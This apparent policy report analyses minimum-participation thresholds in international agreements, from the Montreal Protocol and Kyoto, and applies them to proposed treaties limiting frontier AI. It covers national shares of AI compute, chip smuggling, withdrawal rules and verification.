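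The same clause can do harm when countries differ. Suppose restraint costs one of the ten countries, Norland, 3.5 instead of 1. Norland would lose 0.5 even if everyone took part. With a threshold of nine, the others can leave Norland out, and its participation would be worth another 0.3 to each of them, or 2.7 in total. With a threshold of ten, they get nothing without Norland and 2 each with it, so they would pay up to 18 to bring it in. The higher threshold therefore lets Norland demand over six times as much for the same restraint.

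If Norland objects to the treaty on principle, no payment may be enough. The nuclear test ban is close to an example of this. A threshold works best when it is high enough to make the willing countries depend on one another, but low enough to be met without the countries that will refuse whatever they are offered. Negotiators have to guess which countries those are. The threshold set at Kyoto could be met if one very large emitter refused to join, but not if two did.

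### Evidence from experiments

Researchers have tested these clauses by giving volunteers money and letting them form groups. Gerber and her co-authors compared three rules: everyone must join, only some must join, or the group tries for everyone first and settles for some if that fails. The weaker rules did not produce more agreements. The researchers concluded that requiring everyone to join worked best because it left no room for free riding.

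Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009) report a less encouraging result in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*. When the group's total contribution had to reach a minimum, players often failed to coordinate on doing so, although all of them would have gained. The threshold applied to money contributed rather than to membership, so the experiment is a looser match for a treaty that binds nobody until enough countries have accepted it.

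In a third experiment, reported in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), players chose the threshold themselves. According to the paper, almost all environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause, but researchers know little about how well these clauses work.

Gerber's result is a poor argument for requiring unanimity in real treaties, because laboratory volunteers know what they will gain and have no parliaments or military rivals. They also don't decide to refuse before the voting begins, as India did in 1996.

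### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal negotiators used trade restrictions as well as the threshold to bring countries in. Under Article 4, parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined, within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban those imports as well. They agreed to consider a further ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which could have covered many electronics.

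From 1993, the treaty discouraged exports to non-parties by no longer letting parties subtract them when calculating consumption, so a ton of CFCs sold to a non-party counted against the seller's own limit. The treaty aimed to change what non-parties did whether or not they signed, so a non-party could escape the import bans if it supplied data showing that it complied with the treaty's limits and the parties decided that it did.

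Such bans would normally conflict with MFN treatment when the outsider is a WTO member. GATT Article XX allows exceptions, subject to conditions, for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources. No government has brought a case against the ozone restrictions.

To see how trade restrictions change incentives in the example of ten identical countries, suppose an outsider loses 0.2 for each participant that restricts trade with it.

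| Other countries taking part | Join | Stay out, normal trade | Stay out, restricted trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Under normal trade, a country always does better by staying out, but under the restrictions it does better by joining once four others have joined. Each new participant then strengthens the incentive for the next, so a threshold of five would be enough to start the process. The threshold would not have to be so high that the treaty fails if any one country stays out, and no country would have to threaten to abandon the treaty.

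Participants also lose trade with outsiders. If each participant loses 0.2 for every outsider, seven other countries must join before joining is worthwhile for the next one. The restrictions are therefore easiest to sustain when the founding group has most of the market, and the two-thirds-of-consumption rule ensured that it did. If every country eventually joins, none of them loses trade.

The process can also fail to start. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to a shared benefit such as a stable climate creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what it expects the others to do. If too few countries expect the treaty to succeed, countries stay out because joining would not be in their interest.

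Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. The trade restrictions probably helped, but countries had other reasons to join. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to meet the limits, and chemical companies were finding substitutes for CFCs. China and India held out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined the following year and India in 1992.

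## 2025–2026: What share of frontier AI could be counted

The ozone and climate treaties measure their thresholds in chemicals or emissions. For limits on AI, the obvious candidate is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Governments could also count large training runs, leading developers, or advanced chips at the factory.

Analysts usually state compute in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's speed in operations per second relative to Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most public estimates come from one private research group, Epoch AI. Even the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' AI clusters, which are large groups of linked chips.

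### Where the chips are

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) puts the United States at about 75 per cent of world AI compute, China at 15 and the European Union at 5. But the American and Chinese shares match Epoch AI's figures for May, which were based on the physical location of clusters.

Epoch AI's list of clusters is only a sample, covering 10 to 20 per cent of world performance according to an unofficial dashboard, *US vs China*. Abecassis and colleagues count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 231,000 in China, whereas Stanford HAI (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures as a minimum because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

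If the shares are right, the rest of the world has the remaining 5 per cent. A 90 per cent threshold would require both the United States and China, because the others could reach at most 85 per cent without China and 25 per cent without the United States. The two countries together have exactly 90 per cent, so they could start an agreement by themselves.

The United States and the EU would exactly meet an 80 per cent threshold without China, so they would need another participant if the true American share were 74 per cent. No agreement could meet a threshold above 25 per cent without the United States.

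Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production. Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72 per cent ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there, which leaves 18 per cent for all other countries. The earlier estimate put China's share at 15 per cent, but the two estimates use different methods, so the difference doesn't prove that China has fallen behind.

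On the newer figures, the United States and the EU together no longer reach 80 per cent if the EU still has about 5 per cent. They would need another three percentage points from countries such as Japan or Malaysia. With a 90 per cent threshold, the agreement could start without China only if every other country with AI chips joined.

### Who owns them

A data centre that Microsoft builds in the Gulf counts towards the host country's share if governments count by location, and towards the American share if they count by ownership. The gap between the two counts could grow. The Carnegie Endowment warned in June 2026 that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were making it harder to build in the United States, while Gulf states were offering developers energy and capital.

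Both ways of counting are defensible, because the host country can inspect the building and cut off its electricity, while the owner's home country can give the company orders. An agreement that relied on inspections would have reason to count by location.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This figure leaves out SpaceX and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, so the full American share is higher.

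Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data to put China's share at around 11 per cent, but it counts the power that the chips draw instead of the operations they can perform. Counting power gives a larger share to a country with less efficient chips. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the unit before agreeing on a percentage.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers who owns AI chips from manufacturers' accounts, company statements and press reports. It gives a range for most estimates and puts a significant minority of chips in an "Other" category. It also counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so it attributes very little compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs.

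### Smuggled and rented chips

The ownership data exclude chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI used reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and evidence of resale inside China to estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

By these figures, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.3 million were legally imported or made in China. Dividing by Stanford HAI's world total gives the following rough shares.

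| Smuggled chips counted (H100-equivalents) | China's share | Most that all others could reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 92% |
| 290,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 660,000 | 12% | 88% |
| 1.6 million | 17% | 83% |

Whether a 90 per cent threshold could be met without China thus depends on chips that smugglers have tried to keep out of the records. In any official count, declaring every chip would increase China's bargaining power before the agreement started, but hiding some would make the limits easier to evade afterwards.

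Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's compute. Renting has generally been legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Counting by location would assign rented chips to countries such as Malaysia, while counting by ownership would assign them to the cloud company's home country.

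Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, shows how hard counting AI chips can be. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A treaty secretariat would struggle to count all the chips in a country, given that the manufacturer needed several visits to find those of one customer.

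In August 2026 a US government agency was mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

### Chip production

Advanced chips are easier to count at the factory because few factories can make them. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much specialised memory and how much of TSMC's advanced production and packaging the main chip designers used each quarter.

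If governments assigned each chip to the country where its manufacturer is based, Taiwan could meet either threshold alone, and neither the United States nor China would be needed to reach it. Taiwan's trade counted towards the Information Technology Agreement before Taiwan joined the WTO, but China would probably refuse a security treaty that took effect when Taiwan signed. Taiwan could limit only new chips, because those it had already sold would keep running in other countries.

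If chips are counted by where their designer is based, the United States accounts for nearly all of the world's AI compute. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of it, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That would be roughly 2 or 3 per cent of the world total, so the United States could meet a 90 per cent threshold alone.

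Forecasts of Chinese AI chip production vary widely. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that China's largest contract manufacturer could make tens of millions of Huawei processor dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and a finished AI chip also needs memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get memory from abroad.

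### Training runs and developers

Much of the world's compute is not used for frontier AI. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose ads and recommend videos, and Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier developers. Governments that want to limit the most capable systems might therefore prefer to count training runs above a set size.

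A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026, adds up the estimated training compute of models in Epoch AI's database by country. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. This method credits a model to its developer's country even if the chips were somewhere else, so it accounts for rented chips better than a count of chips does. But it depends on what developers disclose, so the total leaves out any large model that a company trains and keeps secret.

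Leading developers are the easiest thing to count, but probably the least useful. In October 2026 Epoch AI examined China's six leading AI firms, which together earned about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If a treaty listed those six and six American developers, each country would have 50 per cent of the developers counted. A merger between two of the American firms would reduce the American share even if their computing capacity stayed the same.

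Measuring how much compute each developer uses would be more informative. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five of the top frontier developers, but that is too few to work out national shares.

The next table compares the measures for which national shares are available.

| Measure | United States | China | Pivotal at 80% | Pivotal at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
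| Clusters by location, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | United States | United States and China |
| Compute added since 2022, by location | 72% | 10% | United States | United States; China borderline |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | Over 71% | 8–11% | United States | United States; China borderline |
| New chips by designer's home, 2026 | Over 95% | 2–3% | United States | United States |
| New chips by manufacturer's home | Very little | Very little | Taiwan | Taiwan |

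The EU is not pivotal on any of these measures. China has the strongest reason to insist on the oldest figures, and the United States could prefer a count by chip design, which would let it start or block the agreement alone.

### Shares change quickly

Kyoto's negotiators used emissions from seven years earlier, which gave Russia more weight than its shrunken industry justified. Figures for AI would go out of date much faster. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in world AI compute at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, even if governments ratified an agreement as quickly as they did the Paris Agreement, in eleven months, the figures used at signature would cover only a third of the compute in use by then.

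Growth in AI compute may be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even at that rate, the totals would change greatly within a few years.

A country's share could also depend on another country's export policy. In October 2025 IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of one Nvidia chip, the B30A, it would gain less than four times as much as China.

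Suppose China starts with 10 per cent of the world total, the total grows 3.3-fold in a year, and third countries receive 18 per cent of the new chips. China ends the year with about 5 per cent under the ban and more than 14 per cent if the sales go ahead. The United States could therefore decide, by keeping or lifting its ban, whether a 90 per cent threshold could be met without China.

### Capability spreads faster than chips

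Even an accurate share of compute becomes less informative as developers learn to get similar performance from less compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its developers achieved this largely by choosing the training data more carefully.

Suppose a dangerous system takes 100 units of compute to train when governments sign an agreement. Westmark, which has not signed, has 20 units, and better methods cut the requirement to a third of its previous level each year. After about a year and a half, Westmark can train the system, although it has bought no chips and its share of world compute has not risen.

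Countries can also get capable models without training them, because some developers release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Abecassis and colleagues write that some of these nearly match the best closed models after three months, though elsewhere in the paper they put the general lag at more than six months. They expect governments to restrict such releases as the models become more dangerous, which would slow their spread.

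Counting chips can also hide whose models people use. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services are giving Chinese models a platform to spread. A count by owner would credit an American-owned data centre to the United States whichever country's models it ran.

China's best models trail America's by much less than its share of compute suggests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the gap at around seven months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at six to nine months and estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the compute advantage at nine to one and warns that China could erase much of the US lead overnight by stealing a model or training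 its own on an American model's outputs.

This makes a share of compute a weaker safeguard than a share of trade. An outsider with 10 per cent of world trade in computers would need years to build enough factories to take over the market. If China had 10 per cent of world compute and stayed out of an AI agreement whose participants stopped at their current models, it could probably match them in well under a year.

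Smaller outsiders would take longer, but perhaps not very long if they could buy the chips. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. An agreement could meet a 90 per cent threshold on the day it took effect, and a serious new competitor could emerge outside it before the next annual figures came out.

### What customs data offer

The WTO Secretariat could calculate the technology agreement's coverage without special inspections because customs services already record imports and exports. The importing and exporting countries each record the same shipment, so analysts can compare the two figures.

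Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. It does give investigators a lead, which a company's statement about its own data centres seldom does.

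Customs data could support a count of AI chips, as they already do in Epoch AI's October estimate, but only roughly. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) covers about 200 countries using one customs code for processors and another for servers and related machines. The figures it published in March 2026 ended in 2023. According to World Trade Atlas, codes of this kind also include ordinary processors and computers.

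The records also miss chips that never cross a border, so Epoch AI has to estimate domestic production separately. Trade figures cover one year at a time, so they don't show whether a chip imported in 2024 is still running in 2027, or whether its owner has scrapped it or moved it abroad without declaring it. Customs officers have no reason to track a chip after it leaves the port, and they do not record who rents it.

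## 2025–2026: Whether a coverage threshold would work for limits on AI

Very few governments would have to agree for an AI treaty to cover most of the industry. The United States and China together have about 80 to 90 per cent of the world's AI compute, depending on the estimate. An agreement with a coverage threshold could therefore start with those two and a handful of others, without waiting for some 190 governments, most of which have no frontier developers.

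A threshold would also let a government commit itself to limits without being the first to apply them. Suppose Norland ratifies a treaty that limits the training of new models and takes effect once countries with 90 per cent of the world's compute have joined. Its companies can carry on as usual until their main competitors face the same limits. Finke notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. A threshold could help people in that position, who might slow down if they were sure others would too.

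Tariff negotiators accept 90 per cent coverage because the remaining 10 per cent costs them little, but leaving the same share outside an agreement to limit AI could be enough to defeat its purpose.

### What an outsider gains

If Westmark stays out of a tariff deal, it sells more bicycles to the participants, and their consumers still benefit from lower prices. Under a limit on AI, however, the participants' restraint helps an outsider like Westmark catch up with or overtake them. Chips may become cheaper because the participants buy fewer. Researchers who can no longer do their work at home may move to Westmark, and even a few could make a large difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds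 are critical to frontier development.

An example shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose three countries, Norland, Sudland and Westmark, would each lose benefits from AI worth 2 by stopping. If all three stop, each avoids a danger. Norland and Sudland each value that at 6. Westmark may also value it at 6, or at only 1 if it doubts the danger. If Westmark carries on alone, the danger remains, and Westmark gains a lead that is worth 3 to it and leaves each of the others worse off by 1.

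| | Norland | Sudland | Westmark, if it fears the danger | Westmark, if it doubts the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Norland and Sudland stop | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three stop | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

In the tariff model, each country did better outside unless its refusal would make the deal fail. With AI, if Westmark fears the danger, it prefers to stop, provided it can trust the other two to do the same. A threshold that requires all three countries helps give it that trust. Norland and Sudland's threat to abandon the agreement is also more believable than in the climate example, because they would lose by going ahead without Westmark.

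If Westmark doubts the danger, it would rather have no agreement at all, so no threshold can get it to join. Governments' beliefs about the danger therefore matter more than the percentage in the treaty.

The participants could try to get Westmark to join by refusing to sell it chips. If that reduced Westmark's payoff outside the agreement by 5, to −2, Westmark would join, because its payoff inside would be −1. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions similarly. But the tactic works only on countries that depend on the participants for their chips. It would not work on the United States, and it would work less well on China as Chinese manufacturers improve.

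### Total effort and the weakest participant

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems by whose efforts determine the result. Climate change depends on total effort, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant. As long as the virus was spreading in one country, all the others had to keep protecting themselves against it.

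Free riding is the main difficulty when the result depends on total effort. When it depends on the weakest participant, a country that wants the result has good reason to do its part once everyone else has, but one country that cannot or will not do its part can spoil the result for all.

Some AI risks depend roughly on total effort. The damage from fraud and routine cyberattacks grows with their number, and job losses grow with the amount of work that AI systems take over. If participants had 90 per cent of the world's compute and controlled these harms well, most of the harm would disappear even if outsiders did nothing. Outsiders could undo part of the gain by expanding, as factories sometimes move to countries with weaker pollution rules, but the agreement would still be worth having.

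Other risks depend on the weakest participant. A developer anywhere might build a system that nobody can control, or publish a model that helps terrorists make a pandemic virus. Scher and colleagues include superintelligence in this category, meaning AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. They argue that, under present conditions, no country can be allowed to build it even once.

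For these risks, 10 per cent of the world's compute is a large amount. By their calculation, 16 H100 chips would take two years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit they propose. About 390 chips could therefore finish it in a month. An earlier estimate put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so outsiders with 10 per cent would have over 4,000 times as many as they needed. Even for a run a thousand times larger, about 130,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of the world total, would be enough to finish in three months.

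A share also doesn't show how the outsiders' chips are distributed. Ten countries with 1 per cent each are less dangerous than one country with 10 per cent, unless they pool their resources. And a share can stay the same while the number of chips it represents multiplies. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that governments would have to track down old chips as well as new ones, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their proportion of the total.

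Partial coverage may still give participants some time before others catch up. The same authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused, but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. China's participation would thus add only 10 or 15 percentage points of coverage but might make the delay four times as long. The value of the delay depends on whether the participants use it to make AI safer or to bring in the remaining countries.

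Military competition fits neither category well. If Norland fears only Sudland's army, it needs Sudland in the agreement and may care little whether the agreement covers the rest of the world's compute.

### How four proposals would start and treat outsiders

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed draft. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. This limit is strict because DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 larger models by mid-2025. Companies could keep running existing models. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

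None of the draft's 15 articles covers entry into force, so the draft does not specify which governments must ratify first, or how many. Parties would still have to register their chips within 120 days of its entry into force and hold a review conference three years after it. The commentary gives a partial answer by calling both the United States and China essential to any viable agreement. They would also be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so the agreement could not function without either.

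Outsiders would fare much worse than under any trade agreement. Participants would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in participating countries. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, participants could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Export bans between WTO members would probably have to rely on the GATT's security exception, whose scope governments already dispute.

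Finke studies how such an agreement might end, and assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed it. China, the United States and the EU are estimated to have roughly 87 per cent of world compute. NATO members outside the EU, such as Britain and Canada, would bring the group close to 90 per cent without Japan, South Korea, India or the Gulf states. Finke expects participants to press the remaining countries to sign, but plans for the possibility that some capable ones refuse.

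In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional" treaty under which government safety institutes would examine any model above a certain amount of training compute. Governments would have to pause the model's development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The word "conditional" refers to this pause, not to how many countries join. Scholefield et al. consider American and Chinese participation necessary for the treaty to be effective, and they favour using trade and a share in the benefits of AI to attract other countries. One option they discuss, from Robert Trager and others, is for participants to restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not meet international standards.

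In 2025, the researcher Haydn Belfield suggested a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This resembles the procurement agreement, which opens contracts only to its participants. Exclusion from the chips agreement should hurt more, because chips are useful to almost every economy.

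| Proposal | What it would need to start | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, though no article requires it | No AI chips; sanctions and possibly force |
| Finke | Assumes that NATO members and China have signed | Pressure to sign |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The United States and China, to be effective | Trade and shared benefits as incentives to join |
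| Belfield | Cooperation from the countries that export chips | No imports of advanced chips |

### Shares, names and numbers

None of these proposals relies on a share of compute, and negotiators have a good reason to avoid one. If a 90 per cent threshold is meant to require the United States and China to join, negotiators can name the two countries instead. They then don't have to agree on whether to count chips by location or ownership, or how many smuggled ones to include.

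A coverage threshold would be more useful if nobody knew which countries would matter when the treaty took effect. But countries' shares change so quickly that China's participation could become unnecessary for meeting the threshold, or a Gulf state's could become necessary, while parliaments were still debating ratification.

| Condition for starting | Who could block it alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
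| 90% of world compute | The United States, and perhaps China | Governments must agree on a disputed and fast-changing count |
| Ratification by the United States and China | Either of them | Leaves open who else will join |
| Ratification by any 45 states | Nobody | Could start without either country |
| Ratification by the United States, China, the main chip-making countries and 20 others | Any named country | More governments can hold out |

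Requiring a minimum number of countries to join, as the electronic commerce agreement does, would be a poor condition on its own, because 45 governments with hardly any AI chips could start an agreement that restrained no major AI power. If named countries also had to join, the minimum would at least ensure that the two largest powers had persuaded others to join before the limits began.

The case for naming chip-making countries is that they could enforce the agreement against outsiders. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan has enough compute to be pivotal if compute is counted by location, but without them the participants could not reliably keep chips from outsiders.

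Taiwan could not easily ratify a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections. It already does this for its nuclear facilities, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Negotiators would also have to decide which benefits to keep for participants. Outsiders would share in any added safety, because preventing a disaster protects everyone, but a sensible agreement would reserve chips, equipment and access to the best models for participants.

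### If an outsider catches up

Participants' share of compute can fall even if none of them leaves. Westmark might buy chips through smugglers or build its own. A promise to hold discussions if coverage falls, like the one China obtained in Nairobi, might be too slow for AI.

An automatic release would end the limits once participants' share dropped below, say, 80 per cent. This would reassure a government that feared being overtaken and might persuade it to sign. It would also send every participant back into the race just when an outsider was becoming dangerous. Companies that expected this would keep their chips and teams ready. If a risk depends on the weakest participant, ending the limits would increase it by adding developers who might cause the disaster.

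A duty to meet within days seems better. The participants could try sanctions or tighter chip controls first, and raise the limit on training only if these failed. The trigger might be a number of chips instead of a percentage. For example, if any outsider appeared to have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, the participants would have to meet even if their own share was still 95 per cent.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the old limits by refusing to agree to new ones. A government that found this intolerable would have to withdraw.

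Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, so that participants can stay ahead of an outsider that has enough chips and could build a data centre in about that time. Almost three quarters of the 86 international agreements in a survey that Finke cites require longer notice. If there were no capable outsider, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. The whole agreement would end after five years unless the parties extended it or agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits.

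A short notice period for withdrawal makes an agreement easier to join, but it gives the other members little time to respond if the departing country is itself the main danger. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Participants might be able to enforce this against a small country, but it is hard to see who could make the United States comply.

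They mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's chips. These would make withdrawal much less attractive, but a government would have to trust that its rival could not use them in an unrelated crisis.

### Holdouts

A pivotal state can demand large concessions for joining, as Russia did over Kyoto. Naming the United States and China would make their power obvious, but they would have it anyway, because an agreement without either would fail for most of the purposes governments have in mind. The nuclear test ban had a different flaw, which was that it gave a veto to many states that could have stayed out without much danger to the rest.

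The draft by Scher and colleagues contains an incentive for China to join, although they do not present it that way. Sales of AI chips between participants would carry a presumption of approval, so China could legally buy American chips that Washington now restricts, as long as inspectors could monitor their use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. American negotiators would therefore have to believe that the danger justified that loss, or find something else that China could offer them.

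Smaller steps could reduce what a holdout can demand. The same paper outlines a path that starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance, with binding limits coming later. Each step would give both sides practice in checking the other's claims, but also another chance to bargain.

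### Legitimacy

Other governments might reasonably ask why two countries should decide what everyone may do with AI. Under the draft, any company planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A university in Norland would need the same approval, though Norland would have no vote. The United States and China could also amend the agreement for all its participants.

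Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who has the power to develop AI, and that a small council can act quickly. The two powers would also pay for the organisation and give up the most. These are better reasons for letting them lead than for letting them change other countries' obligations without consent. An open tariff agreement avoids this problem because outsiders gain without accepting any obligations.

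*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers an alternative. It proposes a council of 15, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. All participants would meet at least once a year with one vote each, and no amendment to the main text would bind a participant without its consent. This would be fairer, but a majority could outvote the United States or China on most decisions, which might keep them from joining.

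Governments could let the major powers set emergency limits for a short period but require wider approval to extend them. Latecomers should also have a right to join on the original terms, as the Warwick Commission proposed for trade.

### Verification

Sceptics doubt that rivals could check whether China or the United States had stopped. That depends largely on the size of the site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, since the chips alone draw about 70 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Small sites matter because, at their proposed limit, a few hundred hidden chips would be enough for a banned training run within weeks.

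Limits on AI would become harder to enforce each year as training methods improved, and improvements can come suddenly. According to research cited in the proposal, the transformer architecture brought around two years' worth of progress at once. The proposal would therefore ban some research as well as large training runs. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and examine training code, which is far more intrusive than comparing customs records.

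Their draft also has a fixable weakness. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still monitor the other with satellites, spies and informants, and a veto would arouse suspicion. The related draft requires only a majority of its council's 15 members.

A coverage threshold would add a timing problem. Participants would need chip counts before the agreement took effect to know whether they had met the threshold, but they would register their chips in the 120 days afterward. Negotiators could solve this by starting the agreement in two stages. Governments would first declare their chips and admit inspectors, and the limits would begin only once the chips had been counted. The first stage would also show whether verification worked before anyone had to stop training.

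### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are still far from negotiating anything of this kind. On 9 November 2026, nine governments signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but states that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. Neither list includes the United States or China.

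The signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. The declaration sets no limit on training and no penalty for breaking a promise. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it has no effective means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

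The signatories have not even settled on the same wording. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

Countries other than the United States and China together host at most 18 per cent of world compute, so the nine governments would fall far short of a useful threshold. The companies that signed matter more. They include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta. Their signatures show that some leading developers will make promises that the American government has not endorsed, though those promises do not bind the government.

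The UN Security Council had already met to discuss AI on 23 September, as the Paris Call mentions. On 23 November, two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China.

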